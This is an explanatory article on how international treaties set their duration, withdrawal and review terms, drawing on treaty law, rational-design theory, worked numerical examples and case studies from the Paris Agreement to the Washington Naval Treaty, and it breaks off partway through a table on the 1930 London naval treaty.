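# Duration, withdrawal and review clauses in international treaties

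## What duration, withdrawal and review clauses do

Duration, withdrawal and review clauses set how long an international treaty lasts, how a state may leave it and when its members reconsider its terms. They usually come after the articles on what the states have promised one another, among what diplomats call the final clauses. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares negotiating them to talking about divorce before a wedding.

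Negotiators can give a treaty an end date, so that it lapses unless its members agree to renew it. They can also leave its duration open and let members withdraw when they want to. Withdrawal ends a treaty between two states, but a treaty among many usually stays in force for the remaining members. A third option is to design the treaty to last and include a procedure for revising it. Most treaties combine these approaches. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, has no end date, lets a member leave on a year's notice, and provides for a collective review every five years.

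### The clauses and how they combine

A *party* is a state that has consented to a treaty that is in force for it. A *fixed term* is a stated period after which the treaty ends unless the parties renew it. The International Coffee Agreements, for example, ran for five to seven years each, and their members expected to renegotiate at the end of each term. If the parties do not agree to renew a treaty, it *lapses* when its term ends, without anyone having to denounce it.

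A treaty of *unlimited duration* has no end date, but many such treaties allow withdrawal. One example is the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, which any party may leave if it fully explains its reasons. If a treaty has no clause on its ending, lawyers presume that it continues until all the parties agree to end it.

*Withdrawal*, also called denunciation, is a lawful act by which one party ends its own obligations. Some lawyers would reserve the word denunciation for treaties between two states, but treaty texts use both words for the same thing. Treaties commonly delay withdrawal in two ways. The *notice period* is the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect, most often six or twelve months. The *wait period* is the time after entry into force during which no party may give notice. Notice gives the remaining parties time to persuade the withdrawing party to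 stay, or to prepare for its departure. In arms control, the value of notice depends on how long it is compared with the time needed for *breakout*, a state's fast move from compliance to the capability the treaty forbids. Three months' notice is of little use if the forbidden weapon takes two months to build, and of even less use if the work began in secret.

Helfer identifies five types of withdrawal clause in drafting handbooks published by the United Nations and other organisations. Some clauses allow a state to leave at any time. Others bar withdrawal for a number of years. A third type allows it only at set intervals, and a fourth only on a particular occasion, such as a named event. Under the fifth, a state leaves automatically when it ratifies a later agreement. Drafters also add their own refinements. For example, under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the treatment of people in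 war, a state that gives notice of withdrawal while at war stays bound until peace comes.

An *escape clause* lets a party set aside an obligation for a time while it stays in the treaty. *Suspension* halts performance of a treaty without ending it. Both matter because, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party cannot withdraw from one article and keep the rest.

A *review clause* obliges the parties to meet at set times and examine how the treaty works. Review alone does not change any obligation. The parties need an amendment to do that, and by default an amendment binds only those that accept it, so members of the same treaty can end up bound by different terms. An *adjustment* avoids this split by changing a treaty's limits for all parties without new ratification. It is best known from the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

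Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, sorts such devices by whether one state can use them alone. A party can withdraw or invoke an escape clause on its own, while amendment, suspension and limited duration are collective. In practice, the difference matters when the parties disagree. Under a fixed term, a party that wants out can decline to renew, and the treaty ends. If the duration is unlimited, that party has to give notice and wait, and its partners keep the treaty's benefits in the meantime. Many bilateral agreements combine an initial term, which the parties may extend, sometimes by silence, with a right to terminate on notice.

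### Exit where the text is silent

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties between states. Most of its rules on exit are defaults that negotiators can replace with their own terms. Under Article 42, a party may leave a treaty only as the treaty itself or the Convention allows. Article 54 lets a party withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time with the consent of all the other parties.

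Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination or withdrawal. A party may not withdraw from such a treaty unless it is clear that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

This wording hides a disagreement in the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the draft. Helfer traces it through the reports of two British lawyers. In 1957, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption that a treaty with no clause on termination or withdrawal lasts indefinitely and ends only by mutual agreement. He made exceptions for treaties that by nature allow exit, such as alliances and commercial agreements. In 1963, Sir Humphrey Waldock rejected the general presumption and listed kinds of treaty instead. A state could leave trade treaties,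 alliances, agreements on technical cooperation or arbitration, and the founding treaties of international organisations. Those that would "continue in force indefinitely" included boundary settlements, peace treaties, disarmament treaties and treaties that codify general international law.

The two men disagreed less than their quarrel suggests, because Waldock too leaned against withdrawal from treaties on neither list, unless a treaty's nature or circumstances clearly marked it as temporary. But the lists divided the Commission and later the governments, and only the phrase about the treaty's "nature" survived, without examples. Article 56 therefore does not settle whether a state can withdraw from a disarmament treaty that has no exit clause. The state would have to argue that such treaties are temporary by nature, even though the Commission's own rapporteur had grouped them with boundary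 treaties and peace settlements during the drafting. That difficulty is a good reason to write an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements in one random sample that Helfer cites had none.

State practice has not settled whether a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause. In 1971 Senegal denounced two such conventions on the law of the sea, arguing that they favoured rich fishing nations. Britain replied that no party could denounce them alone and that it did not accept the denunciation as valid. The United States left an optional protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, without giving twelve months' notice.

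### North Korea and the civil and political rights covenant

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the two main UN human rights treaties, has no withdrawal clause, but North Korea tried to leave it in August 1997. On 21 August a UN sub-commission adopted a resolution critical of the country. Two days later its foreign minister wrote to the Secretary-General that his government was withdrawing, and that it was exercising a right of self-defence that no international rule or procedure could restrict. According to Evatt's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, no state had given such a notice since the covenant came into force in 1976.

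The UN Secretariat answered with a legal memorandum, which the United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997) reproduces. North Korea was not a party to the Vienna Convention, and the covenant was older than the Convention, so the Secretariat applied the Convention's rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Helfer treats it as an open question whether Article 56 is customary law. The Secretariat first looked for an intention to allow exit and found evidence of the opposite. The covenant's Optional Protocol allows denunciation, as does the convention on racial discrimination, adopted a year before the covenant. Since negotiators had included exit clauses in these related treaties, they probably did not forget to include one in the covenant.

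The Secretariat judged that the covenant belonged by its nature to Waldock's class of codifying treaties, and added that human rights treaties express values from which no state should retreat. It also found no fundamental change of circumstances, because a resolution by a body outside the covenant did not change North Korea's obligations under it. North Korea could therefore withdraw only under Article 54, with the consent of every other party. At least one party, Denmark, told the Secretary-General that it did not consent.

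The UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises the covenant, reached the same conclusion that autumn in *CCPR General Comment No. 26* (1997), relying on the same comparison with related treaties. It added that the rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, and that a government cannot take them away by leaving the covenant. Helfer presents the Secretary-General's view as a different legal theory based on Article 54 alone, but the memorandum works through both halves of Article 56 before it reaches Article 54.

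North Korea confirmed its position in November 1997 but in effect gave it up by sending the Committee an overdue compliance report in 2000 and taking part in the examination the next year. At least the first half of the argument that prevailed against North Korea does not depend on human rights. If drafters of similar treaties usually include an exit clause, leaving one out looks deliberate.

### Breach, changed circumstances and what a leaver still owes

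The Convention also provides grounds for ending a treaty that do not depend on the treaty's exit clause. One is *material breach*, which Article 60 defines as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty, in whole or in part.

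The remedy for breach is weaker in a multilateral treaty. The other parties can terminate the treaty only if they agree unanimously. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of every other party, any innocent party may suspend its own performance towards all. Disarmament treaties fit this description well, because a state that keeps to its limits while a rival rearms is exposed whatever the remaining members do. Even in these cases, another party's breach allows a single party to suspend the treaty but does not give it a right to leave.

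Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, applies only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot invoke the article against a boundary treaty, or when the change results from its own breach. The foresight condition is a problem for treaties on weapons or technology, because parties that included a review clause because they expected the field to change will find it hard to argue that they did not foresee the change.

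A state that invokes these grounds must notify the others in writing, with reasons, and normally allow three months for objections. If someone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they do not reach one within twelve months, any party to the dispute can start conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding. The International Court of Justice has a role only in disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which states may never depart. A state can revoke a notice of withdrawal until it takes effect.

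Under Article 70, a state that withdraws from a treaty must keep performing it until the withdrawal takes effect. The withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the treaty had already created. Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights in May 1999, and the Inter-American Commission kept its jurisdiction over what the state had done before the denunciation took effect. Article 43 adds that a state remains subject to any duty that binds it independently of the treaty, under custom for instance. The parties can also agree that some obligations will last longer. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends.

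Helfer sees these rules, taken together, as a deterrent because they make it hard for a state to announce its withdrawal and breach the treaty almost immediately. They are less effective against a state that is willing to comply until its notice period ends and then do what the treaty prohibited.

### The supreme-interests clause

Arms control treaties have their own exit formula, the *supreme-interests clause*, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article IV (UK government, 1964) makes the treaty's duration unlimited but gives each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", the right to withdraw on these grounds if the events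 are "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". The party must give the others three months' notice.

The three governments negotiated the treaty in Moscow in July 1963 and did not all want a withdrawal clause. The US State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records that Lord Hailsham, for Britain, supported an American text. He insisted that the clause refer to nuclear explosions, since this was a test ban, and told the Soviet side that the reference would restrict withdrawal, not expand it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, generally opposed any withdrawal clause and worried about the effect on public opinion. The text of 25 July, printed in Hansard (1963), the record of the British parliament, has a withdrawal clause that does not mention explosions. It allows withdrawal over any extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject matter.

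The words "if it decides" let the party that wants to leave judge whether events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty and whether its supreme interests are in danger. Helfer notes that arms control treaties generally work this way and that, unlike most treaties, they require reasons for leaving. The 1963 text requires only notice, but the American–Soviet treaty of 1972 on anti-ballistic missiles took over the formula and added a duty to state the events in question. A party that named no event, or one unrelated to the treaty's subject, would not meet the treaty's terms, and its withdrawal would have no legal effect. Otherwise the other parties can protest, as they have over North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under a similar clause, but the clause itself gives no court or council the power to overrule the decision.

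A supreme-interests clause makes withdrawal easier than Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does. A state invoking the clause decides for itself whether its conditions are met, while a state that pleads changed circumstances under Article 62 has to meet conditions that others may contest, through a procedure that allows them to object.

### Article 28 of the Paris Agreement

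Article 28 of the Paris Agreement (UK government text) lets a party withdraw without giving a reason and restricts only the timing. A party may give written notice at any time once three years have passed since the agreement entered into force for it. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or on a later date given in the notice. The depositary, which keeps the treaty and receives these notices, is the UN Secretary-General.

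The United States has now used this clause twice. The first time, it had accepted the agreement on 3 September 2016, and the agreement entered into force for the country on 4 November 2016 (World Nuclear News, *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement*). When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, it still had to wait more than two years before it could give notice. In a letter of 4 August 2017, which the UN circulated, it could therefore only state its intention to give notice "as soon as it is eligible to do so" (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2017). It gave notice on 4 November 2019, the third anniversary of the agreement's entry into force for the country and, according to the United Nations (2019), the first day on which it could do so. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, about three years and five months after the announcement.

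The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement far more quickly than it had left. President Biden's government deposited a new acceptance on 20 January 2021. The UN Climate Change's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021) gave the date of entry into force as 19 February, 107 days after the exit. Article 21 sets that date at the thirtieth day after the deposit, and the agreement has no extra waiting period for a state that rejoins.

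The second US exit from the Paris Agreement took a year and a week. Trump signed the order to leave on the day of his inauguration in January 2025, as DW (2026) reported. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) dates the notice to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026. The waiting period did not delay this exit. Even counted afresh from the US return in February 2021, it had run out on 19 February 2024. A waiting period of this kind protects a treaty in its early years with each party, and after that only the notice period delays withdrawal. The agreement's review clause did not affect the timing either, since the first five-yearly stocktake fell in 2023, between the two exits.

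Under the third paragraph of Article 28, a party that leaves the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, also counts as having left the Paris Agreement. The Convention has the same three-year wait and one-year notice, but the wait had expired for the United States in the 1990s. Under these terms, the American government could have left the Paris Agreement within a year of its 2017 announcement if it had been willing to leave the Convention too.

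The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records a US notice of withdrawal from the Framework Convention on 27 February 2026, with effect from 27 February 2027. Only parties to the Framework Convention may join the Paris Agreement, so unless the United States revokes the notice before it takes effect, a later president who wants to rejoin the Paris Agreement, as the country did in 2021, will have to rejoin the Framework Convention first.

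## Why states limit the life of a treaty or allow exit

Since about 2000, political scientists and lawyers have tried to explain why states make some treaties open-ended, like the Paris Agreement, and let others expire after a few years, like the International Coffee Agreements. Most of them treat a treaty as a risk. A state signs without knowing how burdensome the treaty will be, what its partners will do or who will govern at home in ten years. Clauses on duration and exit limit that risk but also make the partners' promises less certain, so negotiators have to weigh the two effects.

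### Fitting the clause to the problem

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states create institutions to further their own goals and design them accordingly. They define institutions as explicit arrangements that states and other international actors negotiate to govern behaviour, so a treaty between two countries counts even if it has no staff or headquarters. If they are right, treaties end in different ways because they deal with different problems, not by accident of drafting.

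The theory of *rational design* rests on four assumptions. States are self-interested and design institutions to advance their joint interests. They value future gains enough to make cooperation possible. Negotiating and running an institution takes resources. States are also risk-averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed result to a gamble with the same average result.

The theory links the features of a problem to the design of the institution that states build to solve it. A problem can be hard because states disagree over how to divide the gains, because they are tempted to cheat, because there are many of them or they differ greatly in power, or because they are uncertain about something important. In response, states can vary the institution's membership, the issues it covers, the tasks they give to a central body, the voting rules and the flexibility of its terms, for example through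 duration and exit clauses.

Koremenos and her co-authors distinguish *adaptive* from *transformative* flexibility. An escape clause is adaptive because it lets a government deal with a special problem, such as a sudden rise in steel imports from a few countries, without changing the rest of the agreement. Transformative flexibility lets the parties remake the agreement through a renegotiation clause or a sunset provision, which ends the agreement unless they negotiate and ratify it again. Withdrawal fits neither category well, since it removes a member without changing the text.

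Flexibility helps with only some kinds of uncertainty. States may be uncertain about the state of the world, meaning the consequences of their own and others' actions. For example, nobody knows how much oil lies around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which several countries claim. States may also be unsure whether their partners are complying, or what those partners want. Koremenos and colleagues expect flexible terms to help with uncertainty about the state of the world but not with uncertainty about behaviour. An end date can protect a state if an arms treaty has unexpected effects, but the state needs inspections to find out whether its rival is hiding missiles.

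### Koremenos's two models of limited duration

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model in which states do not know how their agreement will divide the gains between them. They learn this as they gain experience with the agreement, and if they have limited its duration, they can then renegotiate the division. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more likely they are to want a limited term followed by renegotiation.

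*Noise*, which in the model means variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, weakens the case for a limited term. Suppose that a country's catch falls after it signs a fishing treaty. The quota may be too low, or the cause may be unusually warm water, which has nothing to do with the treaty. When there is a lot of noise, the parties know little more at the end of the term than they did when they signed, so a chance to renegotiate is worth less to them. A term should therefore be long enough for the parties to learn something from it. Koremenos applies the model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties, she argues, faced this kind of uncertainty and adopted the solution that the model predicts.

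Koremenos's later model, in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), concerns events that change a treaty's value after the parties have signed it. States negotiate the best agreement they can with the information they have, but they cannot predict or control what happens afterwards. A state that expects such changes may refuse to commit itself at all. A finite duration insures the state against this risk because a bad deal will eventually end.

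She derives three hypotheses from this model. States are more likely to choose a finite duration when uncertainty is greater and when they are more risk-averse. They are less likely to choose one when it costs more, for example because renegotiation is expensive. She reports that a random sample of agreements strongly supports all three.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical treaty, two states each gain 5 a year for the first five years. Circumstances then change, with each state equally likely to benefit from the change. For the next five years, one state gains 16 a year and the other loses 6. Their combined gain is still 10 a year, but it is divided differently.

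Suppose each state is risk-averse and counts every unit of loss three times. How much is the treaty worth to such a state on the day it signs?

- If the treaty is permanent and allows no exit, the state gains 25 in the first five years. After that, it has an even chance of gaining 80 or of losing 30, and it counts the loss as 90. The average of plus 80 and minus 90 is minus 5, so the treaty is worth 20.
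- If the treaty allows exit but the parties do not strike a new bargain, the losing state leaves after five years and the treaty ends for both. It is worth 25.
- If the treaty has a five-year term and the parties then renegotiate an equal split, each state gains 5 a year for all ten years. The treaty is worth 50, minus the cost of renegotiating.

A risk-neutral state, which counts gains and losses equally, values the same arrangements differently.

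| Arrangement | Risk-averse state | Risk-neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, no exit | 20 | 50 |
| Exit, no new bargain | 25 | 25 |
| Five-year term, then renegotiation | 50 minus the cost | 50 minus the cost |

The risk-averse state does better with a fixed term than with a permanent treaty as long as renegotiation costs less than 30. A right to leave is a cheaper form of protection, and the state would do better with that once renegotiation costs more than 25. The risk-neutral state does not need a fixed term, because it would pay to renegotiate and get nothing in return. It would also prefer a treaty that neither side can leave, because the loser of the coin toss will want to leave whatever its attitude to risk, and its departure will end a treaty that still produces 10 a year.

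The example also shows the effect of uncertainty. If the coin toss gave one state 8 a year and the other 2, neither would lose anything, and even the risk-averse state would value permanence at 50. With the original figures, a more risk-averse state that counted losses five times would value permanence at minus 10, so it would refuse to sign a permanent treaty but would accept one it could leave.

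### Escape clauses that cost something to use

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model escape clauses for two countries that have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. Each government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of its domestic firms, and the weight it gives to profits changes unpredictably. An unexpected price shift, a new technology or a change in domestic politics can make the firms' demand for protection hard to resist. In each period, a government knows how strong this pressure is at home, but not how strong it is abroad or will be later.

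Without an escape clause, the two countries face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by raising its barriers whatever the other does, but both do worse if both raise them. They can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but then a single period of extreme pressure can end the agreement. With an escape clause, a government under pressure can raise its barriers for one period, accept a penalty and return to the agreement. Its partner does not retaliate, because it may need the clause itself later.

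The size of the penalty determines whether this works. Suppose that a government would pay at most 10 to break the rules once and keep the agreement. If the penalty is 4, the government complies when the benefit of protection is 3. When the benefit is 6, or even 20, it pays the penalty and then returns to compliance. A penalty of 1 is too low, because the government then uses the clause even for a benefit of 3, and the agreement achieves little. A penalty of 15 is too high and makes the agreement so rigid that it is unstable, because when the benefit reaches 20, the government abandons the agreement for good rather than pay the penalty.

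In the model, a government pays the penalty voluntarily and in public because it wants the other members to keep trusting it. The institution only has to check that the government has paid and tell the other members, so there is no need for an international police force to collect the penalty.

Rosendorff and Milner find support for their argument in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its escape clause, Article XIX, allowed a country to protect an industry that imports had seriously injured, but the country had to compensate the exporters or accept retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which target imports sold below fair value and require no compensation, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. These figures fit the prediction that governments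 use less burdensome clauses more often, though the two devices also differ in the evidence that a government must produce. The negotiators who created the WTO made the escape clause easier to use by barring retaliation for the first three years of its use.

Rosendorff and Milner point out that the ABM and INF arms control treaties, and most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, had no clause that allowed a temporary breach, although some allowed withdrawal and some had time limits. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands to break an arms agreement than to break a trade agreement. Another reason may be that a temporary breach is more dangerous in arms control, since a country can tolerate a year of its partner's steel tariffs more easily than a year of forbidden missiles. Koremenos and colleagues observe that where a first strike could paralyse an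 opponent, the problem of enforcement far outweighs any concern about how many weapons each side gets.

### Exit as insurance and as leverage

Helfer similarly describes an exit clause as an insurance policy, which lets a state end its cooperation with little loss if the agreement turns out badly. More states will therefore ratify the treaty, and they may accept deeper or broader commitments than they would if they could not leave. Helfer quotes Harold Tobin, who argued in 1933 that a right to leave wins over doubtful states because it removes their fear that changed conditions will make membership inconvenient or even dangerous. An exit clause also gives an unhappy party an alternative to staying in and secretly violating the treaty.

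Once a treaty is in force, an exit clause allows a party to leave, or credibly threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Because the other parties know this, they have less reason to invest in their own compliance. Negotiators therefore have to make exit difficult enough to discourage opportunism, but not so difficult that states refuse to join, or join and then break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome. Helfer thinks this is why exit clauses vary so much. Negotiators can adjust the difficulty of exit through notice periods and waiting periods, for example.

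States have also used exit to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, in the 1970s and 1980s and withdrew its funding. It rejoined after using this pressure to change other members' behaviour. The Soviet Union and its allies had temporarily left both bodies and the World Health Organization in the 1950s. In the mid-1990s, the United States and the European Communities left the old GATT, which gave developing countries special benefits, and ratified the WTO agreement as a single package. Developing countries then had to accept a broad set of obligations that favoured American and European interests.

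Helfer's survey also includes exits that had motives other than bargaining. Bolivia and Ecuador left the convention on settling investment disputes in protest at a system they considered biased towards investors. Countries that wanted to join the European Union came under pressure to denounce their investment treaties with the United States, until the EU agreed to accept amendments instead. In other cases, a state leaves an old treaty because it has joined a newer one on the same subject, and its overall commitment does not shrink. The insurance theory explains the protests fairly well, since those states had concluded that the deal was bad, but it explains less well why a powerful state would leave a tolerable agreement to get a better one.

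In the worked example, the state that loses 6 a year can use the threat of leaving as leverage. Its partner, which gains 16 a year, would rather pay it something than lose the treaty. Any payment between 6 and 16 leaves both at least as well off as without an agreement. The value of 25 for a treaty with exit is therefore pessimistic, because it assumes that the two states never talk. If they do, a right to withdraw can lead to renegotiation even if the treaty has no end date.

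### When learning ends a good agreement

Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model an agreement that two parties cannot renegotiate but either can leave at any moment. The agreement favours one of them, but neither knows which. From time to time a dispute arises that the text does not clearly settle, and someone has to rule on it. Only the favoured party ever wins such a ruling, so both learn from the first ruling who is favoured.

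In a simple example with invented figures, an agreement gives the favoured party an average of 2 a year while it lasts and the other party nothing. Without an agreement, each would get 0.5. A party will join only if it sees at least a 25 per cent chance of being the favoured one, because a quarter of 2 is 0.5. If both believe that the first party has an 80 per cent chance, the second expects only 0.4 a year and refuses to join, even though the agreement would have produced 2 a year in total instead of 1. If both consider the odds even, they sign, but the loser of the first ruling learns that it can expect nothing and leaves. Every agreement in the model eventually ends this way, including those that benefit the pair as a whole.

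If one party would win rulings faster when favoured than the other would, a longer time without a ruling makes it less likely that this party is the favoured one. It may eventually leave the treaty even though no ruling has been made.

Bowen and colleagues conclude that slow rulings can be better when an agreement also benefits people outside it, such as consumers who pay lower prices. If those benefits count for enough, the best pace is the slowest that will still persuade both parties to join. If the parties' own gains matter more, immediate rulings are best. Their main example is the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. The United States repeatedly lost cases over its use of special tariff protection, and in 2019 it disabled the body, complaining of judicial overreach. The example only partly fits the model, because the United States stayed in the WTO.

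In Bowen, Lammert and Levkun's model, learning destroys the agreement because the parties can only stay or leave. In Koremenos's learning model, the parties can use what they learn to change the division of the gains, which makes a limited term useful. A treaty that allows exit but has no procedure for revising its terms is closer to the first model.

### Commitment, hold-up and power

Critics of flexible treaties argue that easy exit weakens the commitment that makes a treaty worth signing. Bond notes in *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* that firms are more willing to commit resources to a foreign market when the countries have committed themselves to lower tariffs. A company that builds a factory to supply that market needs access for much longer than a six-month notice period. In the more general model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*,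 an economics working paper, uncertainty about future domestic policy makes cooperation attractive, but the possibility that a state will renege reduces the optimal degree of cooperation.

This seems to contradict Helfer's claim that exit clauses allow deeper commitments, but the two arguments make different comparisons. The working paper considers the risk that a state will go back on its word, which remains even without an exit clause because a government can simply break the treaty. Helfer compares a treaty that has an exit clause with one that does not. Baccini, Dür and Elsig's *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* finds that deeper preferential trade agreements also tend to be more flexible, although the link is weaker for democracies. This is evidence against the idea that states must choose between depth and flexibility, but it does not prove that flexibility made the depth possible,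 since states that promise a great deal have more reason to ask for a way out.

A fixed term raises a different problem, which economists call *hold-up*. As the end date approaches, one party can demand better terms in return for renewing, and a partner that has already adapted to the treaty is in a weak position to refuse. In the worked example, suppose that one state has closed factories to comply and would lose 4 a year if the treaty ended, while its partner would get 0. Renewing the treaty still produces 10 a year in total, which is 14 more than the two would have without it. If they split that difference equally, each gets 7 more than it would without the treaty, so the state that adapted gets 3 a year and its partner gets 7. For the state that adapted, a fixed term is now better than a permanent treaty only if renegotiation costs less than 20, rather than 30. A state that foresees this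 may avoid adapting to the treaty in the first place.

Elections can make the outcome of such talks harder to predict. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model negotiations in which one government may lose office and its successor may reopen the deal. Any later talks start from the deal made before the election. In their model, the threat of a change of government sometimes helps the negotiations and sometimes makes them fail, and it affects how the two states divide the gains.

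Defenders of fixed terms reply that permanent treaties also create a bargaining problem. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rosendorff and Milner discuss, argues that states bargain harder and delay agreement longer when they care more about the future, because they will have to live with the result for a long time. A fixed term lowers the stakes of the first negotiation. Rosendorff and Milner accept this but still consider renegotiating a whole agreement by far the most burdensome kind of flexibility, and they expect an escape clause to succeed more often. A right to withdraw does not avoid hold-up either, since a party can threaten to use it at any time after the waiting period, whereas a fixed term concentrates the threat around a date known in advance.

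Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power of states, see no point in asking which clause is efficient, because they think institutions do little more than reflect the interests of the strong. Koremenos and colleagues answer that states would not fight so hard over the design of institutions if it made no difference. They add that institutions do not adjust quickly when power shifts. Japan and Germany, for example, have not been able to reverse the 1944–45 decision that denied them permanent seats on the UN Security Council, despite their later economic strength.

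That example shows that rules can outlast the balance of power that produced them, but also that the victors of the war wrote those rules. The rational-design theory includes differences in power among the features of a problem, but the bargaining itself is deliberately left out. Rosendorff and Milner assume two identical countries, and they concede that unequal ones would want different penalties. The country that absorbs shocks more easily would prefer a higher penalty. Their model therefore explains why two countries would want an escape clause better than it explains whose version they would adopt.

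States also have reasons to disagree about duration that concern power rather than efficiency. A state that expects to grow stronger has reason to want a short term, so that it can bargain again from a better position, while a state that expects to decline has reason to want a permanent treaty. Even a clause that treats all parties alike can favour some of them. Any member could leave UNESCO, but a small contributor's departure would have put less financial pressure on the organisation than the departure of the United States.

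## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, limited the largest warships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The historian Roger Dingman, in an account for the U.S. Naval Institute, calls it the world's first naval arms limitation treaty. Japan was a rising state when it signed, and so had reason to want a short treaty. The treaty ended on 31 December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice. One interpretation is that the end date gave Japan a lawful and scheduled way out. Another is that the term secured more than a decade of restraint, because the powers would never have accepted such limits permanently.

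### Limits on ships, guns and bases

After the First World War the largest navies were planning to expand. Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the biggest naval programme in American history. When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers stop building capital ships, scrap some of their existing ones and fix the ratio between their fleets.

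The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. It sets these totals:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
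| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan's share was 60 per cent of the American total in both classes, which gave the ratio its usual name, 5:5:3. The capital-ship totals were ceilings for the fleets that would gradually replace the existing ones. To begin with, Britain could keep 580,450 tons and Japan 301,320. No capital ship built or bought under the treaty could exceed 35,000 tons, and none could carry guns above 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the powers agreed not to start new capital ships for ten years from November 1921.

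Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the navy advising Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, to accept less, because a failed conference would start a shipbuilding race that Japan could not win. In return for accepting a lower ratio, Japan kept its prized battleship *Mutsu* and obtained a freeze on American, British and Japanese bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, so an American fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan would have weaker bases on the way.

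The treaty restricted smaller warships only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Each power could build as many of them as it liked.

### Review, suspension and termination

Article XXI provided for two kinds of review. A power that considered its naval security materially affected by changed circumstances could call a conference, which could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. The United States also had to arrange a conference as soon as possible eight years after the treaty took effect, to consider any changes made necessary by "possible technical and scientific developments". The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) dates the deposit of ratifications, which brought the treaty into force, to 17 August 1923, so the technical review was due after 17 August 1931.

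Article XXII allowed a power at war to suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. If the other powers could not then agree on temporary changes, any of them could suspend its obligations too.

Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936. If none of the five powers gave notice of termination at least two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one of them did. A power did not have to give a reason, and its notice ended the treaty for all five. They then had to meet in conference within a year.

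The date in 1936 was therefore a minimum, and the treaty would have continued if none of the five powers had given notice. A power that missed the cut-off at the end of 1934 could still end the treaty on two years' notice. Notice on 1 March 1935, for example, would have ended it on 1 March 1937. The Four-Power Treaty on Pacific islands, from the same conference, had a similar clause with shorter periods. It was to run for at least ten years, after which any party could end it on twelve months' notice.

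### The London treaty of 1930 and its escalator clause

Competition soon moved to the smaller ships. Costlow notes that the Japanese navy intended its new heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit such ships, partly because the Americans and British quarrelled over the size, armament and number of cruisers. The powers reached agreement in London in 1930, when the Depression made cuts in naval spending attractive.

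NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the tonnage three of the powers could have at the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Heavy cruisers are those with guns above 6.1 inches.

| Category | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
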